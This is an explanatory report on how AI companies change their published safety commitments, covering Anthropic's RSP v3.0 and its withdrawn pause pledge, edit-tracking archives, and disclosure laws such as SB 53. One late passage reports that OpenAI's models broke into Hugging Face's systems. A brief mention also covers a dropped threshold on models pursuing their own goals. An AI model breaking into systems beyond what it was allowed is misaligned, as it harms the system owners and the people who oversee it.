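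Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections and promised to maintain them. It also kept a commitment to delay its most powerful models if it has a significant lead over every competitor, or if all the competitors with similar models can make a strong case that theirs are safe and Anthropic cannot yet do the same. This commitment applies only to models that could roughly double the pace of AI progress, and it covers situations in which Anthropic would lose relatively little by waiting or its rivals had already shown that the safety work could be done. Anthropic has not promised to wait in the harder case, where a careless rival is close behind.

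The Risk Reports are meant to make up for some of this. Anthropic must say when it thinks its models pose significant risks, even if other companies' models are just as risky. If rivals' behaviour is a major factor in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must approve the report.

### How fully Anthropic acknowledged it

Anthropic announced that the text had changed without waiting for anyone to discover the edit, and it explained its reasons at length. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, also discussed the decision in an interview with TIME. This was far more than Google had offered a year earlier.

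The post is less direct about the pledge itself and never uses the word "pause". In it, Anthropic says it is adopting "more realistic unilateral commitments" and restructuring the policy, but leaves readers to infer which commitment was unrealistic. Anthropic is plainer in the policy document, where it writes that the previous version committed it to bringing its models' risks down to acceptable levels whatever other developers did, that this has changed, and that a pause by one company could make the world less safe. Together, the two documents amount to an announced reversal, while the post alone is closer to a partial acknowledgment.

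The policy's account of the old promise is not quite accurate. It leaves out the footnote about rivals, which since October 2024 had allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements in much the situation it was now worried about. The omission made the old promise look more rigid than it was, and the case for dropping it look stronger.

The changelog adds almost nothing. Its entry for version 3.0 consists of two sentences, one calling the update "a comprehensive rewrite" and the other linking to the post. Anthropic's version history offers redlines for version 2.2 and for every version since 3.0, but not for 3.0 itself. A redline of a complete rewrite would be hard to read, as it would have been for OpenAI's framework in April 2025, so a list of withdrawn promises would have been more useful. Several smaller ones went without an explanation:

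- The old policy covered radiological and nuclear weapons and listed cyberattacks as a subject of continuing assessment. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, noted that all three had gone and that Anthropic gave no reason.
- Anthropic had promised to notify a US government body if a model needed more than ASL-2 protection. The governance section of version 3.0 has no equivalent.
- Earlier versions included a line saying that the policy helped Anthropic meet its White House and Seoul commitments. Version 3.0 omits it, and Anthropic did not explain how the new policy fits with its Seoul promise to hold back models that were too risky.

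Anthropic also removed a threshold that it was close to reaching. Under the old policy, once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, Anthropic had to explain in writing how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February 2026, it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that this was getting harder to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the threshold with a much higher one. The practical loss may be small, because Anthropic had just published a report on the model's sabotage risk, and the new Risk Reports cover similar topics. Still, the post does not mention the change, which readers would want to know about.

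### The reception

Mowshowitz, who had warned readers not to rely on OpenAI's list of changes, thought that openly withdrawing a promise showed more integrity than silently breaking it. But Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) adds two criticisms to Anthropic's own list of what had gone wrong: the company was not doing enough to prepare for ASL-4, and it had changed requirements when they became inconvenient.

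Williams and Freund, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, reacted negatively at first but came to a similar view. They argued that Anthropic had three options if it could not build adequate safeguards in time. It could keep the promise and stop, and so fall behind. It could keep the promise but invoke the footnote, which would tempt it to argue that it was adding little risk even when that was untrue. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and offer something in return. They preferred the last option and considered the Risk Reports and the roadmap real gains.

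The two specialists were calm partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause. That prediction was reasonable, but it means they had already given little weight to the policy's best-known promise. They still saw harm in losing it, because a company that released a model in breach of its own pause rule would face a public outcry, while one that publishes a report admitting to high risk and carries on probably won't. They also worried that other companies would cite Anthropic's example to weaken their own frameworks without becoming any more open. And they thought Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals.

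Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), but conceded that people had easily come away thinking that Anthropic had irrevocably bound itself to its commitments, and that the company was responsible for that impression. One less forgiving critic replied that Anthropic employees had said exactly this in more than a dozen conversations, and had asked to be held to it. On this view, Anthropic broke a promise in February 2026, and its candour came too late for anyone who had already relied on that promise.

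A reply to Karnofsky's post made a different objection, that a company has not committed to pausing under some condition if it can rewrite the rule when the condition approaches. If that is right, Anthropic was more at fault for using the word "commit" in 2023 than for the later withdrawal.

In its defence, Anthropic said from the start that the policy would evolve, and it changed the rule before the situation it feared had arisen, so it never trained or released a model while openly defying the pause. But it had put the pause in bold, singled it out to a government and promised to budget for it, which is not how a company usually presents a provisional plan. Turner's complaint about Google, that a principle is supposed to bind people before the hard case arrives, also applies here. Mowshowitz and the harsher critics are judging different things. Withdrawing a promise openly is better than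 breaking it in secret, but people still end up with less than they were promised.

### Later versions in 2026

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026, each time publishing a redline and a numbered or itemised summary. Version 3.1, on 2 April, clarified two passages that readers had found unclear. In one clarification, Anthropic said it remained free to pause development whenever it thought that appropriate, even if the policy did not require it, and correctly added that this had been true of version 3.0. Anthropic did not mention in the summary that pausing had been an obligation in 2023.

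Version 3.2, on 29 April, gave the trust power to request outside reviews of the Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers, a tightening that Anthropic described plainly.

The summaries are less helpful about the thresholds. In version 3.3, on 26 May, Anthropic revised its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". It used the same phrase in July for its threshold on automated research. Readers have to open the redline to find out whether each new threshold is easier or harder to reach.

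Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July and was still the latest in November. It loosened a check introduced in version 3.0, under which Anthropic had promised to share the complete Risk Reports with all staff who held regular clearance, partly so that they could object if the public version left out too much. Anthropic now has to share them with at least 200 employees. The web summary shows the old and new rules side by side, so readers can see the change without an archived copy, but it doesn't explain the reduction. Anthropic did explain another change in the same list, which lets a report describe risks as of an earlier date, saying it wanted to avoid rushed analysis of very recent changes.

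## How archives and trackers detect unannounced edits

Archives save dated copies of web pages, and trackers also compare those copies and flag the differences. When OpenAI dropped its ban on military use and Google dropped its weapons pledge, someone had to compare an older copy of the page with the new one to see what had changed. Readers could see what Anthropic changed in July 2026 without an archive.

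Public tracking of policy edits is older than any of these promises. In 2009 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group, launched a site that tracked 44 policy documents and used a diff engine to highlight changes. In *TOSBack*, the programmer Simon Willison called it a fantastic idea.

### From a web page to a list of edits

Detecting an unannounced edit takes six steps: choose the pages, capture them on a schedule, strip out menus and formatting, run a diff, separate real changes from cosmetic ones, and look for an announcement. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (Tao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes most of these steps in detail. The paper covers privacy policies, but the same procedure works for any published promise.

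Companies move pages, which makes it harder to choose which ones to track. OpenAI moved its privacy policy to a new address, so Tao and colleagues had to search the Wayback Machine's list of saved pages for the old location. Companies also move text between pages. In February 2025 xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, moved its section on European privacy rights into a separate addendum. Someone tracking only the main policy would have recorded a deletion, although the rights were still listed on the website.

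A program then saves each page at regular intervals. Some downloads fail, and a tracker that saves an error message in place of a policy will report that the company deleted the whole text. Tao and colleagues' program retried failed downloads up to three times, five seconds apart, and they discarded any copies that were still broken.

The program then strips out footers and other material that isn't part of the policy. If it leaves too much in, it raises false alarms. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) for 29 June logs a modified sentence in OpenAI's usage policy, but OpenAI had only added a language menu above the text. Another of its records, from 26 July, logs a change between two identical texts.

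To compare two versions of a document, Tao and colleagues' program splits both into sentences and ignores exact matches. It pairs each remaining old sentence with the most similar unused new one and gives the pair a score between 0 and 1. The score is twice the number of matching characters divided by the combined length of the two sentences. If the score is above 0.5, the program counts the old sentence as modified, and otherwise as deleted. Any new sentences left over count as additions.

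Take the invented surveillance ban used earlier to illustrate a diff. The sentence "Customers may not use our models for surveillance." has 50 characters. Adding "unlawful" before "surveillance" brings it to 59, counting the extra space:

```
similarity = (2 × 50) / (50 + 59) ≈ 0.92
```

The program would treat this as a light revision, although the added word greatly weakens the ban. The score measures only how much the wording changed, so a person has to read the results to judge changes in meaning. Two members of Tao's team labelled every edit by subject and agreed on 92.8% of them before discussing the rest. That rate is high partly because most edits were additions, which often came in groups.

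Automatic summaries can introduce errors at this stage. ConductAtlas (2026) compared copies of OpenAI's safety page from 28 May and 2 June and reported that OpenAI had removed three sentences about feedback and testing. Two of them were still there, word for word. The third was a button label followed by the message "Your browser does not support the video tag." When that message disappeared from the page, the program joined the neighbouring sentences and miscounted them. The summary correctly added that OpenAI's stated commitments had not materially changed. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI · Usage Policies* contains a more basic error, quoting a clause about access to Anthropic's Claude as though OpenAI had written it.

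Software helps least with checking whether a company announced an edit. A company may give notice in a changelog, a blog post, an email or an in-app banner, and web archives rarely save the last two. *The Governance of Intimacy* (2026), a study of romantic chatbots, found that two Chinese services, Xingye and Zhumengdao, promise to notify users of major changes and tend to do so inside the app. Under xAI's terms for Grok, changing the "Effective Date" at the top of the document counts as notice to users worldwide.

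A company can also overwrite the notice that explains an edit. In October 2025, OpenAI's usage policy linked to a help page about that month's update. OpenAI has since put its summary of the November 2026 changes at the same address, so anyone who wants the earlier explanation needs old copies of both the notice and the policy.

### Dating an edit

Captures can show only that a company made an edit after the last copy with the old text and before the first copy with the new text. Suppose a tracker saves a page twice a day:

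| Capture (UTC) | Text |
|---|---|
| 4 March 2026, 06:00 | Old |
| 4 March 2026, 18:00 | Old |
| 5 March 2026, 06:00 | New |
| 5 March 2026, 18:00 | New |

The company changed the page in the twelve hours between the second and third captures. In San Francisco, which is eight hours behind UTC at that time of year, those captures were made at 10 a.m. and 10 p.m. on 4 March. If the company is based there, it would be right to date the edit 4 March, even though the first capture with the new text is stamped 5 March UTC.

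If the second capture had failed, the window for the edit would be 24 hours. If the only copies were from 12 February and 9 March, it would be 25 days, which is often too long to be useful. For example, Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before it released Claude Opus 4. With captures 25 days apart and no changelog, an outsider might not have known whether the edit came before the release.

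Datasets built to count edits can make those edits harder to date. Tao and colleagues kept only the first capture of each version and deleted the duplicates. This works for counting, but the deleted duplicates usually include the last capture of the old text, which helps date the edit. Whatever its schedule, an archive also misses any edit that a company makes and reverses between two captures.

Archived copies are better evidence of when a policy changed than the date printed on it. Databricks, a software company, keeps on its documentation site a copy of OpenAI's usage policy printed on 3 October 2025. It already contains the new rules and a changelog entry dated 29 October, when they would take effect. OpenAI had therefore posted the text at least 26 days before the date on it, so events in late October cannot explain the edit. The printout establishes only that the edit was made by 3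 October, and establishing the earliest possible date requires a copy of the old text.

### Who keeps the copies

The Wayback Machine, run by the non-profit Internet Archive, has the widest coverage. It automatically saves pages from across the web, and anyone can ask it to save a particular page. It is usually the first place to look for an old promise, but it saves pages at irregular intervals and may have very few copies of a page that drew little interest.

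Open Terms Archive covers much less of the web but keeps to a schedule. It records the terms and policies of online services, and it has run two collections on generative AI, both with captures twice a day:

| Collection | Services | Documents | Dates | Server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 48 | 141 | 26 September 2023 to 1 December 2025 | London |
| Current | 12 | 56 | Since 11 November 2025 | Bremen |

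A legal clinic at Sciences Po, a university in Paris, started the 2023 Open Terms Archive collection to see how well AI services complied with draft laws. Volunteers later took it over. The current collection follows major providers and supplies data to a research archive at the University of Bremen. The two collections overlapped for twenty days, so a service in both should have a continuous record, but at least 36 services from the first are missing from the second. The current collection has nearly five documents per service, compared with about three in the first. Both concentrate on terms and policies, so they could easily omit a page of principles like Google's or a list of commitments like Anthropic's.

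Commercial services sell the same kind of monitoring to legal departments. ConductAtlas' *AI & SaaS intelligence* describes capturing documents daily, comparing individual clauses, rating the severity of changes and sending alerts. The European Commission also keeps a public database of platforms' current and past terms, although it has little on AI. In July 2026, *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) retrieved 480 documents from it covering 31 very large services, including 47 documents for TikTok Shop and one for Meta AI.

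The Midas Project, which spotted Anthropic's deletion in March 2025, focuses on safety promises. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes the group's Watchtower dashboard as tracking both changes to companies' safety policies and violations of them. The group had already compared sixteen companies' conduct with their promises at the Seoul summit and announced that they had fallen short (The Midas Project, 2025). People who know the subject are more likely than a general tracker to notice that a missing sentence matters. But the group campaigns for stricter oversight, and deciding that a company has broken a promise takes more judgment than showing that a text changed. Its reports are most useful when readers can compare the old and new wording.

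Companies sometimes keep old versions of their own policies available. OpenAI's usage policy links to its previous version, and Anthropic archives its commitments page. This is less common among smaller services. Of the platforms examined in *The Governance of Intimacy*, only Grok offered earlier versions of its terms.

### What researchers have measured

Because policies are mostly text, researchers can store them in the kind of system programmers use for code, which records every revision. *Privacy Policies over Time* (2020) describes a collection built this way, containing more than a million archived privacy policies spanning over two decades.

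Tao and colleagues applied the approach to AI companies. They collected 74 versions of privacy policies and 115 supplementary documents from 11 providers, up to August 2025, and found 3,463 sentence-level edits. OpenAI accounted for 22 of the 74 versions and Anthropic for 13. None came from Google or Meta because their main policies cover the whole business. For those two companies, the researchers used only documents specific to their AI services.

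Most companies edited the sections on what data they collect more than any others. Many edits coincided with product launches. Others followed pressure from regulators, usually after a delay. About a month after Italy banned ChatGPT in March 2023, OpenAI expanded its explanations. xAI added a European section nearly three months after the Irish data regulator went to court over the social network X's use of Europeans' personal data to train Grok. Tao and colleagues treat these patterns as correlations and caution that their timeline uses capture dates, which don't always match the effective dates in the policies.

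Some edits are small enough that few readers would notice them without a diff. Mistral changed "best practices" to "good practices" in its description of how it filtered personal information out of public data. It also deleted a statement that it used commercially reasonable efforts to remove identifying details from data before training on it. OpenAI removed "may" from "we may aggregate" in its European policy, which turned a possibility into a commitment, and later restored it.

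These resemble silent edits, but the study can't show how common silent edits are because Tao and colleagues examined what changed and when, not whether companies announced it. They also excluded usage policies, where OpenAI's military ban had been, and didn't cover safety frameworks. Their figure of 3,463 isn't a count of weakened promises, since it includes additions, tightened promises and changes of terminology.

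A company can also change what its models do without editing any text. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) built AI Watchman, a system to detect such changes. Every two weeks, they asked models from OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek to repeat Wikipedia passages on 421 social issues. Wikipedia's neutral tone makes it more likely that a refusal is due to the subject rather than the style. They also ran the passages through OpenAI's separate moderation filter.

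Refusal rates ranged from 1.2% to 3.9%. GPT-5 refused less often than GPT-4.1 on almost every subject, as OpenAI had said it would. But in August 2025 GPT-4.1 began refusing far more passages related to Israel, and in early September GPT-5 began refusing passages on medication abortion. Dai and colleagues describe both changes as unannounced and note that the second came as Texas legislators passed a bill allowing lawsuits against people who mail abortion drugs.

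The timing is suggestive at best, because a company can alter refusals by retraining a model or adjusting a filter, without anyone deciding to change the policy on that subject. Dai and colleagues present the findings as leads for further investigation. OpenAI also had not necessarily promised to answer such requests, so these changes are not silent edits. The method would be more informative about a promise if researchers tested the promised behaviour before and after the company changed the text.

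### Changes that appear only in official filings

Trackers watch companies' websites, but companies also make statements to tax authorities and business registries. Changes there can go unnoticed for a long time.

OpenAI's non-profit has to describe its mission in an annual tax return. Its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023 gave the mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The 2024 return dropped "safely" and the phrase about financial return, and gave the mission as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity".

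Alnoor Ebrahim, a management professor at Tufts University, noticed the change while reading the newer form, which came out in November 2025. OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced the change. Claims Journal (2026) reprinted Ebrahim's article the following February. Willison (2026) then applied the tracker's method to the filings, extracting the mission statements from 2016 to 2024 and loading them into a version-control system, where anyone can see each year's edits. Willison also pointed out that the wording has some legal weight, because the tax authority can use it to judge whether a non-profit is keeping to its purpose.

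Fortune (2026) linked the edit to OpenAI's restructuring as a for-profit company. A more innocent possibility is that whoever filled in the form copied the company's standard wording. The new sentence closely follows the mission statement in OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which also omits "safely". The filings confirm that the wording changed, but they don't show why.

Elon Musk founded xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, a business that commits to benefiting society as well as making a profit. According to The Decoder, Nevada law required xAI to have an outsider assess its compliance every year and to publish a report. State records show that xAI ended this status in May 2024, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, which draws on CNBC. According to a news video on Dailymotion, a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology discovered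 the change, and Musk's lawyer was still describing xAI as a public benefit corporation in court filings in May 2025.

Monitoring xAI's website would not have caught this change unless the company had mentioned it there. The registry also dates the change, so readers don't have to estimate when it happened. But someone has to think to check the registry, and few people do so regularly.

### Where captures fail

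Many websites send the browser a nearly empty page and a script that fetches the text. An archive that doesn't run the script properly may save a blank space where the policy should be, so a sentence missing from a capture may have been on the live page all along. The video message that confused ConductAtlas is a mild example of this problem, because visitors whose browsers could play the video would never have seen the message.

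A tracker's location also affects which edits it can detect. OpenAI publishes a separate privacy policy for Europe, and some sites choose which version to show based on the visitor's location. A server in Bremen could miss an edit that applies only to Americans.

Website owners can also block archives. *News outlets like NYT and USA Today are blocking the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine* (Lozo, 2026) cites a Wired report that 241 sites were doing so, including 23 news organizations. Publishers worry that AI companies will train models on the archived copies. The blocking makes press coverage harder to preserve, though it doesn't remove AI companies' policies from the archive. Losing that coverage matters because a company's answer to a reporter is sometimes its only explanation of an edit.

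Archived copies can themselves be altered. In early 2026 Wikipedia's editors learned that the operator of archive.today, which has no connection to the Internet Archive, had changed some of its saved pages. The operator had been in a dispute with the blogger Jani Patokallio. Pixel Envy's *Wikipedia Deprecates Archive.today After Its Owner Seemingly Launched a Targeted DDoS Campaign* quotes Patokallio as writing that, from about 11 January, the archive used its visitors' browsers to flood his blog with traffic. *English Wikipedia deprecates archive.today after DDoS against blog, altered content* (Mitchsavl, 2026) reports that on 18 February editors found saved pages in which the operator had replaced one of their own aliases with Patokallio's name. According to Tom's Hardware, these were copies of a blog post on another site that Patokallio had cited.

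Two days later the editors agreed to stop using the archive and to remove almost 700,000 links to it from English Wikipedia. Under Mitchsavl's article, one editor asked how anybody knew that the tampering went beyond this one dispute. Mitchsavl pointed to the operator's older misconduct, such as running an unapproved bot that added links to the archive. A few days earlier, Mitchsavl had argued to another critic that nobody could trust an operator willing to alter pages in a feud not to alter many more.

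The known alterations to archive.today's pages concern a personal feud, and none of these accounts mentions an AI company's policy. But readers can't tell which of the archive's other pages are intact, so a capture from it now needs support from a second source.

Some trackers publish a hash of each capture, a short string of characters computed from the file. Changing one letter of the file changes the hash, so readers can check whether a capture has been altered. This works only if someone else recorded the original hash, since an operator who controls both the file and the website could replace the file and its hash together. Matching captures from two unrelated archives are better evidence of what the page said.

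### A false alarm about ChatGPT

On 1 November 2025 the news account NEXTA posted on X that ChatGPT had stopped giving specific guidance on treatment, legal issues and money as of 29 October. News sites repeated the claim, including IBTimes UK in *OpenAI Bans ChatGPT From Giving Medical, Legal or Financial Advice*. According to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025), some lawyers celebrated, but their reading was inaccurate.

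The claim came from OpenAI's revised usage policy, which prohibited customers from using its services for "tailored advice that requires a license, such as legal or medical advice", unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved. A usage policy governs what customers may do, and this clause did not require ChatGPT to refuse such questions. Karan Singhal, who led OpenAI's work on health AI, said the model's behaviour had not changed.

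The rule wasn't new in substance either. The Decoder checked OpenAI's changelog and the Wayback Machine for *ChatGPT’s behavior on medical and legal topics stays the same*, and found that older policies had similar warnings without the reference to licences. The older copies were much better evidence than the changelog, which would have been weak on its own because OpenAI had left the military ban out of it in January 2024. The copy on Databricks' site shows that the clause had been public since at least 3 October, four weeks before the alarm. A second copy from OpenAI, printed on 7 November, has the same clause, so the company had not rewritten it in response to the alarm.

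In *Will ChatGPT stop providing health or legal advice?*, the fact-checker Black Dot Research still rated the rumour "somewhat true", depending on what counts as advice. It asked ChatGPT for the documents needed to file a lawsuit in Singapore. ChatGPT drafted templates and gave specific information on which court to use, but described this as general legal information. The rating is generous for a claim about a change, because a cautious answer in November doesn't show that ChatGPT was less cautious in September.

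The October revision did change the policy's tone. FindLaw points out that OpenAI had dropped a line saying users "should have the flexibility to use our services as you see fit" and now referred to setting "a reasonable bar for acceptable use". This change got far less attention than the supposed ban.

OpenAI later narrowed the advice clause. In the version in force since 20 November 2026, OpenAI prohibits "building or offering AI tools that provide others with" such advice without a professional's involvement, so the rule no longer seems to cover people asking on their own behalf. The changelog doesn't mention this, unless OpenAI meant to include it under "requirements for high-stakes uses".

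### Checks before calling an edit silent

The ChatGPT rumour would have failed the first two of these checks:

1. Read the old and new texts in full, and confirm that the company withdrew or weakened something. A similarity score or an automatic summary is not enough.
2. Establish the window from the last capture with the old text and the first with the new. Don't rely on the effective date.
3. Confirm the old wording in a second, unrelated archive, or in a printout or news report from the time. If a sentence is missing from the new capture, check that the page loaded properly.
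4. Search the rest of the company's site for the missing text, including supplements and regional versions, in case the company only moved it.
5. Look for an acknowledgment in the changelog, in notes on the old page, in blog posts and in messages to customers. Use copies from the time of the edit, because the company may have added or overwritten notices since.
6. Compare the date of any explanation with the date of the first outside report, to see whether the company spoke up unprompted.
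7. Ask the company whether it still stands by the promise. As Anthropic's reply to the Midas Project showed, deleted text doesn't always mean a withdrawn pledge.

The fifth check is the hardest to complete, because an outsider can't search every email a company has sent. If the public record contains no notice, the careful wording is that nobody has found an announcement. Customers who received the company's messages at the time may be able to confirm whether there was one.

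## Laws that require companies to disclose policy changes

Since the start of 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish and justify material changes to their safety frameworks. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a similar rule, but most of what companies disclose under it goes to regulators. A similar New York rule takes effect on 1 January 2027. These rules all concern safety frameworks, so for most other documents outsiders still have to rely on archives, or on consumer protection law that the US Federal Trade Commission has applied to changed privacy policies.

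### What California requires

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) requires "large frontier developers" to disclose policy changes. These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The operations used in later fine-tuning count too, so a company can pass the computing threshold by training an existing model further.

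Each of these companies must publish a safety framework on its website and comply with it. The framework must address ten subjects, such as how the company tests for catastrophic risks, how it uses outside testers and what would lead it to update the document. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification", it must publish the new text and "a justification for that modification within 30 days".

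The law doesn't mention redlines, changelogs or old versions. A company that replaces its old framework and adds a paragraph of reasons may well have complied. The law plainly requires only one of the three parts of a full acknowledgment, the reason. It does not expressly require the company to name the promise it has dropped, although justifying a change is hard without describing it.

The deadline also apparently lets a company change its framework on 1 March and publish nothing until 31 March. Until then, even a tracker that saves the page twice a day would record only the old text. If the company followed its new rules in the meantime, it might be breaking the framework on its website, which would be a separate violation, but the law doesn't settle which version applies.

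Companies may also redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. A change like the one Anthropic made to its security standard in May 2025 is an obvious candidate for partial redaction.

Only the state attorney general can sue for the penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Legislators had cut the maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Even for the smallest company the penalty covers, $1 million is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. Companies would probably worry more about a public finding that they had hidden a change to their safety rules than about the fine.

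Employees may do more than archives to reveal such changes. The law protects staff who work on the risk of serious safety incidents if they report a violation to the attorney general, and some of them would know about a change before it appeared on the website. The protection does not cover contractors, whom legislators removed from an earlier draft.

### Would an unlisted cut to testing break the law?

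Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue promises in its framework to test fine-tuned versions of every new model for their ability to help make biological weapons. On 1 March it posts a new framework that limits those tests to models whose weights it plans to release. It lists twelve other changes, with a reason for each, but omits this one. OpenAI left a similar change out of its list in April 2025, months before SB 53 became law.

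The company has published the new text, so it has broken the law only if it was also required to publish a justification for this cut. That depends on whether the cut was material, which the law does not define, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out. There is a good argument that it was, because testing for catastrophic abilities is one of the ten required subjects and the results help determine which safeguards a model gets. The company would reply that it still tests every model in other ways and has changed only its methods. That reply would be more convincing if the company could show that the abandoned tests had never affected a decision.

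If the cut was material, the wording of the law favours the company's critics. It requires a justification for "that modification", and reasons for twelve other changes don't justify this one. The company could argue that the whole rewrite was a single modification, which its general introduction justified. But that reading would let any company hide a serious cut in a large enough rewrite, so a court would have good reason to reject it. No court appears to have ruled on this. On the stricter reading, the company would be in breach after 31 March, and could have avoided this by justifying the cut in a sentence or two by that date.

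The company might break a second rule if it falsely told readers that its list of changes was complete. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. A list introduced with "key changes include", as OpenAI's was, would probably not break this rule.

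A company that removes a promise only from a separate voluntary policy, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, probably has no duty to justify the change. The attorney general could still argue that it does, because the law defines a framework broadly, as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for handling catastrophic risks, and a voluntary safety policy fits that description.

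SB 53 gives companies a new reason to edit their promises, because a developer that fails to follow its own framework can face the same penalty as one that fails to publish it. A company that wants to stop running a test is therefore safer if it first deletes its promise to run the test than if it breaks the promise. The law would encourage silent edits if it didn't also require companies to justify changes.

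### The European code and the New York law

The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers can decline to sign, as Meta did that month, and show compliance by other means. The code's chapter on safety and security, which covers the most capable models, requires signatories to attach a changelog to every update of their safety framework, explaining how and why the framework changed and including a version number and date. The company must then give the EU's AI Office access to the updated framework within five business days.

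The public is entitled only to a summary of the framework and its updates, which signatories must publish only if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes a similar difference in how the two laws treat the reports that companies must write about individual models. California makes these reports public, while under the AI Act they go directly to regulators.

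The company in the example would find its incomplete list harder to defend under the code than in California, because the code calls for companies to explain how the framework changed as well as why. But officials would have to spot the omission themselves, whereas outsiders caught OpenAI's omission in 2025 because they could read both versions.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act closely resembles the California law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended law requires large developers to republish their framework with a justification whenever they make material changes, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The proposed amendment gave them 30 days to do so,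 according to the Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*.

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that, unlike California's law, New York's exempts academic institutions and covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. Neither difference is likely to matter to a company whose chatbot New Yorkers use. Pozza, Scott and White (2026) explain in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that New York is also setting up an office with the power to make rules. This may be the more useful difference, because the office might be able to define what counts as a material change, which California's legislators left open.

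| | California | EU code | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company must provide | New text and a justification | Updated framework, with a changelog saying how and why it changed | New text and a justification |
| Who sees it | The public | The AI Office; sometimes a summary for the public | The public |
| Deadline | 30 days | Five business days | 30 days, as proposed |
| Status in December 2026 | In force | In force for signatories | Starts 1 January 2027 |

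### Preemption and enforcement

No federal statute appears to have displaced the state laws by early December 2026. The last sections of SB 53 say that it does not apply where federal law preempts it. At the end of September, Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Congress was at an impasse over AI legislation, which President Trump still opposed. Duball also reported that states were continuing to pass their own laws despite earlier attempts in Congress to override them.

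SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal government activity. A company that loosened its rules on Pentagon work would therefore have to disclose little under the law.

No regulator seems to have used any of these rules against a company over an undisclosed change. Private plaintiffs have invoked SB 53, but in a lawsuit about hacking rather than a policy change. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, the group that discovered xAI's change of corporate status, brought a class action with a law firm. According to Duball, the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI violated California's computer fraud law, and they cite SB 53 to argue that the company cannot excuse itself by saying the models acted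 autonomously.

The lack of cases doesn't show that companies have complied, because California's law is less than a year old, only one official can seek its penalties, and the violations are changes that a company failed to disclose. Federal agreements may reduce the need for secrecy, since a company can more easily justify a change publicly when it has a legal or contractual reason for it.

### The older route through consumer protection

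The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, including some changes to privacy policies. In its February 2024 warning to AI companies, it applied this existing power to firms that want more training data. In the post, reprinted in The Trichordist's *@FTC to AI (and other) Companies* (2025), the agency explained that these firms can readily get data from their own users, but many have privacy policies that restrict how they can use it, so they may be tempted to simply rewrite the policies.

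The FTC had charged a company with doing this two decades earlier. Gateway Learning, which sold the *Hooked on Phonics* reading programme, changed its privacy policy, without notifying customers or getting their consent, so that it could share their data with third parties. Security Boulevard's *FTC Warns AI Companies About Changing Policies to Leverage User Data* (2024) cites the charges as one of the precedents for the 2024 warning. Loeb & Loeb's *FTC Guidelines on Using Consumer Data for New AI Projects* (2024) concludes from the case that a business that collects data under one set of privacy commitments can't later abandon them on its own through a quiet update, without prominent notice or consent.

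The FTC's warning created no new rule. VentureBeat's *The FTC warned about quiet TOS changes for AI training* called the warning "late in coming" and cited an update Google made in July 2023.

This kind of law suits privacy terms because customers give something up in reliance on them. Gateway's customers had handed over their information under the old policy and could not take it back when the company rewrote the terms, so the FTC could identify who had been harmed and how. By contrast, nobody gave Google personal data in return for its 2018 pledge not to build weapons. The people most at risk from a military system are seldom customers of the company that supplies the AI, and deleting the pledge affected what Google might build next rather than something it already held. Google had also warned readers that its list might evolve.

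Mistral deleted a statement about removing identifying details from training data. That change is closer to what concerned the FTC, at least if the company applied it to data it had already collected.

Consumer law can sometimes apply to a principles page. If a company still advertises a safety practice that it has stopped, and customers choose its product partly because of that practice, the FTC could argue that the company deceived them. A company that removes the promise before changing its conduct has a better defence, and consumer law gives it no general duty to explain the deletion. Consumer law may therefore encourage companies to remove promises from principles pages, while SB 53 requires them to justify similar edits to the documents it covers.

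### The 2026 White House accord

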